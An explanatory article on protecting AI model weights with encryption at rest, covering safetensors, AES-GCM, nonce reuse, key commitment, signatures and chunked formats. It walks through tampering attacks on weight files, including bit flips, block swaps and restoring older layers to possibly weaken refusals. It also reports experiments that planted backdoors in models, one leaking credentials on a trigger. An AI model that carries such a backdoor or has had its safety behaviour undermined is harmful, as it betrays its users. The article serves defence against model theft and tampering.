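# Encrypting AI model files at rest: authenticated encryption, key derivation and protection against theft

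## Model weight files and what encryption at rest means

Encryption at rest means storing data in a form that nobody can read without a secret key. Phones and laptops use it for ordinary files. AI developers who want to keep a trained model private encrypt the files that hold it, because someone who copies those files unencrypted can usually run the model.

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, turns input into output through long chains of multiplication and addition. Training adjusts the billions of numbers used in this arithmetic, called the model's weights, until the output is useful. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how wide each one is, and the order in which the steps run.

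In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) lists only two things that a thief with a copy still needs: the architecture and enough computing power for inference (running the finished model). Inference costs far less than training. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, and puts inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are old, but a gap that large explains why a stolen copy is valuable.

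The architecture is no obstacle to a thief when the developer has published it. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the public page for an open model with 70 billion parameters (individual trained numbers), gives two lines of Python that load the model. Two lines are enough because a free software library contains the architecture. A thief who stole a model with a secret architecture would have more work to do. Even so, RAND considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights, because an engineer can memorize it, many staff need to know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

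RAND counted one case by 2024, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites are about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### A file of 140 GB

The size of a model file is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. The example throughout is a model of 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each:

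70 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes = 140 × 10⁹ bytes = 140 GB

mlsysim's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026), a worked calculation from a tool for modelling AI hardware, arrives at the same figure for Meta's open model Llama 3 70B. Real models are a little untidier. The later Llama 3.3 has 70.6 billion parameters according to mlx-community's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct bf16*, which makes 141 GB. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* lists that model as 30 shards, meaning separate files that together hold one set of weights, most of them between 4.3 and 4.7 GB. Next to the shards is a file called config.json, which records the dimensions of the architecture. It is 873 bytes long.

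An H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, has 80 GB of memory, so the 140 GB file needs at least two. A thief with only one could shrink the file to 35 GB by rounding each weight to 4 bits. This would reduce the model's accuracy by roughly 2 to 5 per cent, according to mlsysim.

A 140 GB file takes about 19 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second. RAND hopes that the size of frontier models will make copying easier to notice or prevent, but it was considering files of terabytes.

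### Inside a safetensors file

Many open models come in a format called safetensors. Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of models, designed it and then gave it to the Linux Foundation in March 2026, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. The specification, in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, is short. A file has three parts:

1. The first 8 bytes hold a number N, the length of the header.
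2. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, a plain-text notation. For every tensor (a block of numbers, such as the matrix of one layer) the header gives a name, a number type, a shape and two offsets, which mark where the tensor's bytes begin and end.
3. The rest of the file is the raw bytes of the tensors, with no gaps between them.

The specification's sample entry has the type F16, which is 2 bytes per number, and the shape [1, 16, 256]. That makes 1 × 16 × 256 = 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 bytes. If this tensor comes first, its offsets are 0 and 8,192. Offsets count from the start of the raw bytes, so the tensor starts at byte 8 + N of the file.

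The layout has no checksum, so if someone changes a few weights in the file, a program will load the altered model without an error. This is one reason the ciphers in the next section detect changes as well as hide the data.

Since the header records where everything is, a program can read the header alone and then fetch only the tensors it wants. Engineers call this lazy loading. It is most useful when several GPUs share a model and each needs only its own part; Hugging Face's *Safetensors*, the user guide, includes a program that takes some of the columns out of a single tensor. For BLOOM, a large open model, Hugging Face reports that loading onto 8 GPUs took 10 minutes with ordinary PyTorch files and 45 seconds with safetensors. (PyTorch is the software library in which researchers build and train many models.)

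Memory mapping is a related technique in which the operating system gives the program a range of memory addresses that stand for the file, and reads each piece from disk only when the program accesses the matching address. If the file is already in the system's cache, the CPU can use the weights without making another copy. A GPU has its own memory, so the program always has to copy the weights into it. Both techniques work only if the bytes on disk are the ones the program needs, and encryption changes those bytes.

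Pickle, the older Python format that PyTorch uses by default, is a separate danger because loading a pickle file can run any code its creator put in it. Encryption does not prevent this, since the code can still run once the file is decrypted. A safetensors file avoids the problem because it contains only numbers and a text header.

### Plaintext, keys and the three states of data

Encryption uses a key to turn plaintext into ciphertext. The glossary entry *plaintext*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes plaintext as data that has meaning without decryption, and NIST defines ciphertext as data in its encrypted form. Seventy billion unencrypted weights count as plaintext even though they mean nothing to a human reader, because an inference program can use them directly.

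Encryption of large files relies on a symmetric key, which Rutgers University's *Goals and Terms* describes as one key that both encrypts and decrypts. Any program that can encrypt weights with a given key can therefore also decrypt them. Such a key is commonly 32 bytes long. Guarding 32 bytes is much easier than guarding 140 GB, but a thief who already has the ciphertext needs to steal only the key.

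Google Cloud's *Confidential Computing* distinguishes three states in which data may need encryption: at rest in storage, in transit between two points, and in use during processing. Model weights are at rest on a drive, in transit on the network between the storage and a server, and in use in the memory of a CPU or GPU. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft, that cloud systems typically encrypt data in the first two states and decrypt it for the third. *Confidential computing*, from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), warns that an intruder could alter data as well as read it while a program processes it unencrypted.

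### Three places to encrypt

What a thief obtains from model weights that a developer describes as "encrypted at rest" depends mostly on which software encrypts them, and the phrase doesn't specify that.

With disk or volume encryption, the drive or the operating system encrypts each block of data as it is written and decrypts it as it is read. Once the volume is unlocked, the key is in memory, and any program with permission to read the model file gets plaintext. So does an intruder who takes over such a program.

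Cloud storage services encrypt a file when it arrives and decrypt it for every request with valid credentials. Plaintext therefore passes through the provider's servers on each upload and download.

The third option is for the application that writes the model file to encrypt the weights before it passes them to the operating system. The file system, storage service and backups then contain only ciphertext. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, built an encrypted extension of safetensors that works this way. They assume an adversary who has the complete model file and every tool for studying it, but not the keys, and aim to make the file useless to that person. A developer could even put such a file on a public website.

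CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor separately and leaves the header readable, with a digital signature to reveal tampering. Encrypting the whole file as one block would be simpler, but it would prevent lazy loading, since a program would have to decrypt everything to find a single tensor. Because the header is readable, anyone with the file can see the names and shapes of the tensors, and RAND thinks a thief might work out the architecture from that kind of structure.

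| Who encrypts | Who can get plaintext | Stolen drive | Stolen cloud credential | Copied file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk or operating system | Anyone with read access on the running machine | Ciphertext | Plaintext, if the credential opens the machine | Plaintext |
| Storage service | The provider, and every account with read permission | Ciphertext | Plaintext, if the credential can read the file | Plaintext |
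| Application | Programs that hold the key, and whoever controls their machines | Ciphertext | Ciphertext, unless the credential also unlocks the key | Ciphertext |

The "stolen drive" column assumes that the key is not also on the drive. For the storage service, the column covers only the provider's own drives. Once a server downloads the file, the copy on its disk is plaintext unless something else encrypts it.

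Application encryption is vulnerable to stolen credentials. A server that restarts and loads its model unattended needs permission to read the file and obtain the key. If one credential carries both permissions, a thief who steals it can get the plaintext, just as with encryption by the storage service. Application encryption improves on the other two layers only if the developer separates the permissions or makes the release of the key depend on something besides the credential. A developer can use all three layers at once.

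### From the training run to the accelerator

Even with application encryption enabled, the weights are in plaintext for much of the time they are in use. The 140 GB file roughly follows this path:

1. Training (plaintext). The weights are in the memory of the GPUs, which update them continually. Swiss AI used 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips for Apertus.
2. Checkpointing (plaintext). At intervals the training program copies the weights into the ordinary memory of its host machines in order to save them. A long run leaves many of these saved versions, called checkpoints, and a thief could run any of them, though the early ones would perform worse.
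3. Writing the file (plaintext in memory, ciphertext on disk). The CryptoTensors prototype duplicates each tensor and encrypts the duplicate, so the original is still in memory while the program writes.
4. Storage and transfer (ciphertext). The file crosses the network and sits in storage without anyone decrypting it. If the developer relied on disk or storage-service encryption instead, there would be plaintext at both ends of every transfer.
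5. Conversion (plaintext). Engineers often change a model before they put it to work. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, for example, is a version of a Meta model at 8 bits per parameter instead of 16, which takes up about half the disk space. A job like this has to decrypt the weights first, and it produces a new file that somebody must remember to encrypt.
6. Loading into a server's memory (ciphertext, then plaintext). The loading program reads the file and decrypts it. In the prototype, a tensor of about 300 MiB takes up nearly 900 MiB for a moment, because there is one buffer for the ciphertext, a second for the decrypted tensor, and a third for the copy that goes to Python. Two of the three are plaintext. The library also keeps decrypted tensors in memory so that it need not decrypt them again.
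7. Running on the accelerator (plaintext). The server copies the weights into GPU memory, where on ordinary hardware they stay readable for as long as the model is in service. That can be weeks, against the minutes that loading takes. Encrypting the memory itself requires special hardware, and the NIST draft by Bartock and colleagues describes a design in which a server receives the key to an encrypted model only after proving that it has such hardware.

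## How authenticated encryption protects a weight file

A program that encrypts a model file needs a cipher that hides the weights and exposes any change to them. The most popular cipher of this kind is AES-GCM, according to *AES-GCM-SIV* (Gueron, Langley and Lindell, 2019), which specifies a close relative. AES-GCM uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which encrypts exactly 16 bytes at a time with a secret key. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) is a set of rules for applying AES to longer data, such as a model file. David McGrew and John Viega designed GCM, and *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) specified it for NIST. AES-256-GCM uses a 256-bit (32-byte) key.

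### Counter mode hides the weights

GCM never runs AES on the weights themselves. It uses AES to produce a long string of random-looking bytes, called the keystream, and combines the weights with that. For one message, meaning whatever the program encrypts in a single operation, the steps are:

1. The program chooses a 12-byte nonce.
2. It joins a 4-byte counter to the nonce, which gives a 16-byte counter block. The authentication tag uses the counter value 1, so the weights start at 2.
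3. It encrypts the counter block with AES. The result is 16 bytes of keystream.
4. It XORs the keystream with the next 16 bytes of the file, which is eight weights at 2 bytes each. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.
5. It adds 1 to the counter and goes back to step 3 until it runs out of weights.

If P₁, P₂ and so on are the 16-byte blocks of plaintext, K is the key, ⊕ means XOR and ‖ means "joined to", then each block of ciphertext is

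Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, nonce ‖ i + 1)

To decrypt, the program generates the same keystream and XORs it with the ciphertext, because applying XOR twice with the same bytes restores the original. The blocks don't depend on each other, so a processor can work on many at once.

### Changing a weight without the key

Counter mode on its own hides the weights well but does not stop someone from altering them. If an intruder flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the plaintext flips at decryption.

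Many models store their weights as bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. The size of a number is 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128). Here is the weight 0.5, before and after a flip of the top exponent bit:

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 01111110 (126) | 0000000 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 |
| After the flip | 0 | 11111110 (254) | 0000000 | 2¹²⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

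If a weight file is encrypted with a keystream but not authenticated, an intruder can change a weight without knowing the key or the weight's value. For a weight of 0.5, the byte that holds the sign and most of the exponent is 3F in hexadecimal. If the keystream byte at that position is A6, the ciphertext byte is 3F ⊕ A6 = 99. The intruder flips one bit and writes back D9. The loading program then computes D9 ⊕ A6 = 7F, and the weight becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸. The flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, so it works on nearly any weight smaller than 1, and a readable safetensors header gives the position of every tensor in the file.

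One such weight would dominate every sum it enters, and the operator would probably notice the nonsensical output. A careful intruder could do more damage, because, as Dworkin points out, anyone who knows the plaintext behind a piece of counter-mode ciphertext can choose which bits to flip and so control what decryption produces. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model in private and leaves some of its layers unchanged. The intruder downloads the open model, XORs those layers with the stolen ciphertext to get the keystream, and can then write any weights into that part of the file.

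A small edit may be enough to plant hidden behaviour. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. In a model of 70 billion parameters, that would be 14 million weights, or 28 MB at two bytes per weight. The attack targeted a built-in memory that only some newer models have, so the figure may not apply to other models.

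### The tag exposes the change

GCM guards against tampering by adding an authentication tag, a 16-byte value that nobody can compute without the key. The tag depends on every bit of the ciphertext and of the associated data, which stays readable.

The program first encrypts a block of zeros to get a secret value called the hash subkey:

H = AES(K, 0)

It then lines up the blocks X₁ to Xₘ: the associated data, the ciphertext, and a last block that records the lengths of both. Starting from Y₀ = 0, it works through them:

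Yᵢ = (Yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Xᵢ) · H

The dot is multiplication in a finite field, a number system in which XOR serves as addition and the product of two 16-byte blocks is again a 16-byte block. Written out, the final value is a polynomial in H:

Yₘ = X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H

Finally the program hides this value with the keystream block that it held back:

T = Yₘ ⊕ AES(K, nonce ‖ 1)

An intruder who flips an exponent bit changes one of the X blocks. To make the tag valid again, they would have to XOR it with that change multiplied by a power of H, and they don't know H.

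An attacker could try to guess the tag for a forged file. With an ideal 16-byte tag, the chance of success would be 1 in 2¹²⁸, but with GCM it grows with the length of the message. Dworkin describes a forgery that succeeds with a probability of about n/2ᵗ, where n is the number of blocks and t is the tag length in bits. For the longest message GCM allows, about 2³² blocks, the probability is 1 in 2⁹⁶, still too low for a practical attack. A 4-byte tag on a message that long would offer no protection. Each successful forgery also leaks information about GCM's hash key H, which makes the next forgery easier. Ericsson's *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025) objects to this property and asks for stricter limits on GCM's use. Weight files should keep the full 16-byte tag, since cutting it to 4 bytes would save only 12 bytes in a file of gigabytes.

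At decryption, the program recomputes the tag from the ciphertext and compares it with the stored tag. The standard allows the program to return only the plaintext or an error. If the tags differ, it must not release any of the plaintext, even parts that are probably intact. Gueron and colleagues warn that programmers may be tempted to break this rule for long messages, because the plaintext may not fit in memory until the check is finished. With a single tag for 140 GB, a loading program would have to process the whole file before it could trust any of the weights. This is one reason to split the file into pieces, each with its own tag, as the next section describes.

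### The simplest encrypted model file

oxionnx, an open-source program that runs models in the ONNX format, encrypts them with AES-256-GCM and writes the least that a decrypting program needs:

| Part | Length | Secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 12 bytes | No |
| Ciphertext | Same as the model file | – |
| Authentication tag | 16 bytes | No |

Encryption adds 28 bytes to the file, regardless of the model's size. The nonce can be stored unencrypted because it is useless without the key. The encryption code is short enough to read in a few minutes, and it shows how much the programmer still has to get right even when the cipher is correct.

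The error message for a failed decryption suggests that the key may be wrong. A damaged or altered file produces the same error, because a tag mismatch doesn't show which input is at fault. An operator might therefore look for another key when someone has tampered with the model.

The code also passes no associated data to the cipher, so the tag ties the ciphertext only to the key and nonce. Someone with write access to the storage could replace the current model with an older one encrypted under the same key, and it would load without an error. Associated data prevents this. If the developer encrypts a shard with the text "model A, version 3, shard 7 of 30" as associated data, a loading program that supplies this text will reject shard 8, as well as shard 7 of version 2. CryptoTensors also leaves the associated data empty, but it signs the header.

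The programs differ in how they choose the nonce. CryptoTensors normally takes 12 bytes from the operating system's random number generator. oxionnx takes 8 bytes from the clock time in nanoseconds and 4 from the file's length, although a comment in the code describes the nonce as random. According to another comment, production users should consider supplying their own nonces, but no function in the module accepts one.

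### Two checkpoints under one nonce

All the checkpoints of a model have practically the same length, so the 4 length bytes in an oxionnx nonce don't distinguish them, and only the clock time does. Two machines with the same key are unlikely to produce the same nonce, because they would have to save at the same nanosecond. But an administrator can set a clock back, and if the clock shows a date before 1970, the code uses zero for the time and every checkpoint gets the same nonce.

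Suppose that this happens to two checkpoints, P₁ and P₂. The same key and the same nonce give the same keystream S:

C₁ = P₁ ⊕ S
C₂ = P₂ ⊕ S
C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Because both files were encrypted with the same keystream, XORing them cancels it out and gives a thief the XOR of the two sets of weights without any key. If a weight was 0.5 in the first checkpoint (3F00 in hexadecimal) and one step higher, 0.50390625, in the second (3F01), the thief gets 0001. The thief can tell that the weight barely moved, but not what it was, because any of the 65,536 possible values could have been the first one. Layers that didn't change between the checkpoints come out as zeros. The XOR therefore reveals which parts of the model the developer was training and roughly how far their weights moved, but this is far less than the thief would need to run the model.

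If two checkpoints, P₁ and P₂, are encrypted with the same keystream, a thief who has both ciphertexts, C₁ and C₂, and knows either checkpoint can recover the other, because P₂ = C₁ ⊕ C₂ ⊕ P₁. The thief can get P₁ if the developer fine-tuned a public model and saved the starting point as the first checkpoint, or if the developer later publishes the older checkpoint.

The tags leak as well. The two messages share the hidden block AES(K, nonce ‖ 1), so it disappears when the thief XORs the tags, a step that Packt's *16.2 GCM security*, a textbook chapter, uses to show how H escapes. Call the number of ciphertext blocks m and write Dᵢ for the XOR of the two ciphertexts at block i. If the lengths are equal and there is no associated data, what remains is

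T₁ ⊕ T₂ = D₁·Hᵐ⁺¹ ⊕ D₂·Hᵐ ⊕ … ⊕ Dₘ·H²

H is the only unknown in the equation, and standard algorithms usually find so few solutions that the thief can try each one. The work grows with the length of the message. A small tensor of 8,192 bytes gives an equation with 512 terms, which is easy to solve, while a 4.7 GB shard gives one with about 290 million. A format that encrypts each tensor separately therefore makes this part of the attack much easier.

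H depends on the key and not on the nonce, so it is the same for every file encrypted under that key. A thief who recovers H from one repeated nonce, even on a small tensor, can therefore forge tags for all those files, and the exponent flip works again on any of them. The damage to secrecy is narrower, because the AES key remains secret and checkpoints with their own nonces stay unreadable.

Dworkin calls the uniqueness of nonces almost as important as the secrecy of the key, and allows two ways of choosing them:

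- **A counter.** One part of the nonce identifies the device and the rest counts its messages. The usual split is 4 bytes and 8 bytes.
- **Random bytes.** At least 12 bytes come from an approved random number generator.

The oxionnx nonce follows neither approved method, as it has no device field and no random part. Both methods can fail in a training cluster. A counter kept only in memory restarts from zero when a job crashes and resumes. The standard requires that a loss of power not cause a repeat, and suggests storing a counter value that is always ahead of the one in use. A random generator can also repeat its output. *SAFE* (Sullivan, 2026), a draft format for encrypted files, notes that restoring a virtual machine snapshot may duplicate the generator's state, after which it produces the same bytes again.

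### How much one key can encrypt

GCM's counter is 4 bytes long and so has 2³² values. Two of them are unavailable for the weights, which leaves

(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes

AES-GCM can encrypt at most 32 bytes less than 64 GiB, or about 68.7 GB, in one message. Two messages of this size hold 137.4 GB, so a 140 GB weight file needs at least three. If a program ignored the limit, the counter would return to its starting value and the keystream would repeat within the file, with the same result as a repeated nonce. Published shards of 4 or 5 GB are well below the limit.

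With random 12-byte nonces, the standard also limits each key to 2³² messages, about 4.3 billion. This limit comes from the birthday problem. Among q random 96-bit values, the chance that two coincide is roughly q²/2⁹⁷. For q = 2³², this is 2⁻³³, just below the 2⁻³² that NIST allows.

Whether a developer is likely to reach the nonce limit depends on the size of the encrypted pieces. A model saved as 30 shards uses 30 nonces per save and would reach the limit after 143 million saves. SAFE cuts files into 64 KiB blocks by default, each with its own nonce, so the 140 GB file needs 2.1 million nonces per save. With one long-lived key, a developer would reach the limit after about 2,000 saves, which is possible in a busy training programme. SAFE avoids this by deriving a new key for every file, as described in the section on HKDF.

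The total amount of data encrypted under one key also matters, but guidance on the limit varies. Dworkin suggests 2⁶⁴ blocks as a reasonable maximum for most applications. Gueron and colleagues calculate that standard modes such as AES-GCM can encrypt at most 2⁴⁸ blocks, or about 32,000 saves of the 140 GB file, if an attacker's advantage is to stay below 2⁻³². Advantage here means the ability to tell ciphertext from random bytes, which falls far short of reading the weights, so a developer who passed 2⁴⁸ blocks would lose some safety margin and probably nothing else.

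### Other ciphers

ChaCha20-Poly1305 replaces both the cipher and the authenticator of AES-GCM. ChaCha20 makes the keystream from additions, XORs and rotations, and Poly1305 makes the tag. *ChaCha20 and Poly1305 for IETF Protocols* (Nir and Langley, 2018) gives the maximum message size as 274,877,906,880 bytes. This is larger than AES-GCM's limit because each value of the 4-byte counter covers 64 bytes of keystream instead of 16. The 140 GB file fits into one message, but a model with more than roughly 137 billion parameters at 16 bits per weight does not. Nir and Langley note that the limit may still be too small for encrypting files and disks.

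If a nonce repeats, ChaCha20-Poly1305 reveals the XOR of the two plaintexts, just as AES-GCM does, but its authentication is less badly weakened. Poly1305 uses a fresh key for every nonce, so an attacker who works out the key from two tags can forge messages only under that nonce.

XChaCha20-Poly1305 is a variant of ChaCha20-Poly1305 with a 24-byte nonce. It combines the key with 16 bytes of the nonce to make a new key, then runs ordinary ChaCha20-Poly1305 with the remaining 8. Repeating a nonce is just as damaging as in the original cipher, but random 192-bit nonces are very unlikely to repeat. By the same birthday estimate, the chance of a repeat is about 2⁻³³ after 2⁸⁰ messages. Nonces would still repeat if the random generator's state were duplicated.

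AES-GCM-SIV limits the damage when a nonce repeats. It reads the whole plaintext once to compute the tag, then encrypts in a second pass, using the tag as the counter's starting point. Two different checkpoints have different tags, and therefore different keystreams, even when their nonces are the same. A repeated nonce reveals only whether two messages are identical. If a developer encrypts each tensor separately, a repeated nonce would still show which tensors had not changed between two checkpoints.

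| Cipher | Nonce | Longest message | 140 GB in one message? | If a nonce repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-256-GCM | 12 bytes | 64 GiB less 32 bytes | No | Reveals the XOR of the plaintexts; attacker can forge any message under the key |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | 12 bytes | 256 GiB less 64 bytes | Yes | Reveals the XOR of the plaintexts; attacker can forge messages under that nonce |
| XChaCha20-Poly1305 | 24 bytes | The same, with a 4-byte counter | Yes | The same, but random nonces practically never repeat |
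| AES-256-GCM-SIV | 12 bytes | 64 GiB | No | Reveals whether the plaintexts are identical |

The second pass slows encryption. Gueron and colleagues measured encryption with AES-GCM-SIV at about two-thirds of the speed of AES-GCM, and decryption at within 5 per cent of it. A program also can't write any ciphertext until it has read the entire message. For random nonces, Gueron and colleagues allow 2³² messages of up to 8 GiB, which covers shards of the usual size.

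"AES-GCM-SIV: Nonce Misuse-Resistant Authenticated Encryption" (RFC 8452) recommends AES-GCM-SIV wherever a system can't guarantee unique nonces, for instance when several machines encrypt under one key, as they might in a training cluster. AES-GCM-SIV encrypts more slowly than AES-GCM, but that seems acceptable because developers write each checkpoint once and may load it many times. Alternatively, developers can keep AES-GCM and give every file a new key, so that two files can share a nonce without harm.

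### The standard under revision

Dworkin's 2007 text is still the current standard. In March 2024, NIST decided to revise it, chiefly to remove tags shorter than 12 bytes and clarify the rules on nonces (NIST, 2024). NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) discusses two complaints, that a limit of 2³² messages is too low for systems with heavy traffic and that a repeated nonce can expose the hash subkey. It lists several proposals, including XAES-256-GCM and DNDK-GCM, that extend the AES-GCM nonce much as XChaCha20 extends the ChaCha20 nonce.

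NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) appeared on 1 June, before any draft, with comments due by 31 July. It proposes a second, wider mode called wGCM, built on a version of AES with 32-byte blocks. The nonce would grow to 24 bytes and the counter to 8, which would raise the 64 GiB limit beyond the size of any model anyone is likely to train. A single tag over a huge file would still be awkward.

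wGCM wouldn't necessarily fix the loss of the subkey. In 2025 NIST expected to deal with that through a separate design, the accordion mode, because changing GCM itself might make it much slower. Campagna, Maximov and Preuß Mattsson (2026), in *Galois Counter Mode with Strong Secure Tags (GCM-SST)*, a draft from July, propose a variant that derives its subkeys afresh for each nonce, so that what leaks under one nonce should be of no use under another. A developer who is choosing a cipher now has no reason to wait for any of this, given that separate keys and moderate file sizes already keep AES-GCM within its limits.

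### One ciphertext, two keys

None of the four ciphers in the table guarantees that a ciphertext with a valid tag can only have come from one key. Cryptographers call this property key commitment.

With AES-GCM, anyone who is free to choose the keys can build a counterexample. The attacker picks two keys and a nonce, and computes the two hash subkeys H₁ and H₂ and the two hidden blocks M₁ and M₂ that finish the tags. They need a ciphertext C whose tag is the same under both keys. If Y(H, C) stands for the polynomial computed with subkey H, the condition is

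Y(H₁, C) ⊕ M₁ = Y(H₂, C) ⊕ M₂

The attacker fills in every block of C as they like except one, X, which the polynomial multiplies by the k-th power of the subkey. All the other terms are known and add up to some value R, so

X · (H₁ᵏ ⊕ H₂ᵏ) = R

One division gives X, and the ciphertext now passes the check under both keys.

An attacker who can make one ciphertext decrypt under two keys will find it harder to make both plaintexts useful. At each position, the attacker can choose what one key will decrypt, but the other key then produces noise. To hide two working models in one ciphertext, they would have to divide the file between the models, in a format that lets the loading program skip the noise. Safetensors is poorly suited to this because it has no gaps between tensors and the header would have to be valid under both keys.

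An encrypted file that decrypts to different weights under different keys can do harm when the recipient has reason to distrust whoever encrypted it. For example, a company could give an outside evaluator one key and its customers another. Both would find that their encrypted files have the same checksum and that the authentication tag is accepted, yet the evaluator would have tested different weights from the ones the customers run. A developer who encrypts checkpoints for its own use under randomly generated keys faces little risk from this.

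The repair adds little overhead. In SAFE, Sullivan puts a 32-byte commitment value in front of the encrypted data. The value is derived from the key, the choice of algorithms and a random value unique to the file. The decrypting program recomputes the commitment and stops if the result doesn't match the stored value. To get around this check, an attacker would have to find two keys that produce the same 32 bytes, which nobody knows how to do with a sound hash function.

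### Tags and signatures

A valid tag proves that someone with the key produced the ciphertext, but not who, because checking a tag takes the same key as making one. If fifty inference servers hold the key to a model, an intruder on any of them can alter the weights, encrypt the result and compute a valid tag, and the other servers will accept the file.

The developer creates a digital signature with a private key, which can stay on one well-guarded machine, and everyone else checks it with a public key that can't create new signatures. A server that only loads models needs the data key and the public key, so an intruder there could read the weights but couldn't pass off altered ones as the developer's. Signatures don't hide the weights, so CryptoTensors offers encryption as well as signing.

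In joint guidance reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend signing open models so that a company can confirm it has received the file the developer published. They advise treating an unsigned model as an open risk because testing shows how a model behaves but can't establish which model it is. Help Net Security also describes a backdoor that the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid in an open Qwen model. The altered model leaked project credentials when it encountered a trigger that ordinary tests would be unlikely to contain.

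If the developer signs the ciphertext, a storage service can check the file without being able to read it. But if the cipher doesn't commit to its key, the company in the evaluator example could sign a ciphertext that decrypts to different weights for the evaluator and the customers, and the signature would be valid for both. Signing a hash of the plaintext weights prevents this deception, because the evaluator and the customers would each hash what they had decrypted, and at least one of them would find that their hash didn't match the signed one.

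## Encrypting files of many gigabytes, and what it costs

If a 140 GB model is encrypted as a single message, the loading program can't release any weights until it has checked the authentication tag for the whole file. It has to either hold all 140 GB in memory until the check finishes, or read the file twice, once to check and once to decrypt. Reading twice doubles the traffic from storage, and someone with write access could change the file between the two passes.

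Developers avoid this by splitting the file into blocks and encrypting each block as a separate message with its own nonce and tag. These blocks are much larger than the 16-byte blocks inside AES. With 1 MiB blocks, a loading program reads one block, checks its tag and passes on the decrypted weights before reading the next, so it needs only a small buffer. Several processor cores can work on different blocks at once. A program that needs a single tensor can decrypt only the blocks that overlap it, and if a disk error damages one block, the operator can restore that block from a backup.

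### Valid blocks in the wrong places

The tag on a block proves that the block is intact, but not that it is in the right place. Suppose a program encrypts every block under one key, stores a random nonce and a tag beside each, and uses no associated data. Someone who can write to the storage, but doesn't have the key, can then do any of the following without making a tag invalid:

- Swap two blocks. In a matrix with 8,192 weights per row, a 1 MiB block holds 64 rows, so a swap can move 64 rows into a different layer.
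- Delete a block from the middle, which shifts all the later weights forward.
- Cut off the end of the file.
- Overwrite a block with one from an older checkpoint, or from another model under the same key.

A safetensors header records where the last tensor ends, so a careful loading program would notice if a file was too short but would miss a swap or replacement, which leaves the length unchanged.

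The intruder can't read the weights or choose new ones, and a random swap would probably break the model. Mixing versions is more worrying, because two checkpoints from the same training run are similar enough that a mixture might still work. If a developer trained version 3 to refuse certain requests, an intruder could put back some of the layers from version 2 and perhaps weaken the refusals. They couldn't check whether this had worked, though, unless they could also send prompts to the altered model.

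### Block numbers and a final marker

The cryptographer Viet Tung Hoang and three colleagues published a remedy called STREAM in 2015. It builds the nonce for each block from three parts:

nonceᵢ = prefix ‖ i ‖ f

The prefix is different for every file, i is the block number, and f is 1 for the last block and 0 for all others. A 12-byte nonce commonly has 7 bytes for the prefix, 4 for i and 1 for f.

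The decrypting program takes the prefix from the file but counts the blocks itself. If someone has swapped blocks 5 and 9, the program tries to decrypt block 9 with the nonce for block 5, and the tag check fails. If someone has deleted block 5, the check fails because the program tries to decrypt block 6 with the nonce for block 5. If someone has cut the file off after block 99, the program uses f = 1 for block 99 because it is now the last block, but the encrypting program used f = 0, so the check fails. Blocks from other files fail because they have a different prefix.

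A random 7-byte prefix is rather short. By the birthday estimate from the previous section, the chance that two of q files share a prefix is about q²/2⁵⁷. This chance passes NIST's limit of 2⁻³² at roughly 5,800 files, or about 193 checkpoints of 30 shards each, under one key. Giving each file its own key avoids this problem.

SAFE, Sullivan's draft file format, gets the same protection from associated data. For each block, the program passes the cipher a label, the block number in 8 bytes and the final marker in 1 byte. With length fields, this comes to 24 bytes, which aren't stored in the file because the decrypting program can recompute them. The nonce can therefore be random. This matters when a developer changes one block of an existing file, because a STREAM nonce would repeat if the program encrypted new data for block 5 under the same key.

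A program that reads only part of a file may never reach the final marker, so Sullivan recommends that it compare the recorded number of blocks with the actual number.

Changing single blocks creates another opening. The old version of block 5 has the right key, number and marker, so an intruder who kept a copy can put it back. SAFE is designed to detect this with a value called the accumulator. For each block i, the program derives 32 bytes, F(i, tᵢ), from a secret key, the block number and the block's tag tᵢ. It then XORs the results together and stores the total:

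A = F(0, t₀) ⊕ F(1, t₁) ⊕ F(2, t₂) ⊕ …

An old block has a different tag, so the total no longer matches. Sullivan argues that nobody without the key can forge a valid accumulator, but there is an exception for an intruder who has kept several copies of the file. Suppose the developer changes block 5 and later block 9, and the intruder has copies from before, between and after the two changes. If R stands for all the other blocks, the three accumulators are

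A₁ = F(5, old) ⊕ F(9, old) ⊕ R
A₂ = F(5, new) ⊕ F(9, old) ⊕ R
A₃ = F(5, new) ⊕ F(9, new) ⊕ R

XORing all three cancels whatever appears twice:

A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ A₃ = F(5, old) ⊕ F(9, new) ⊕ R

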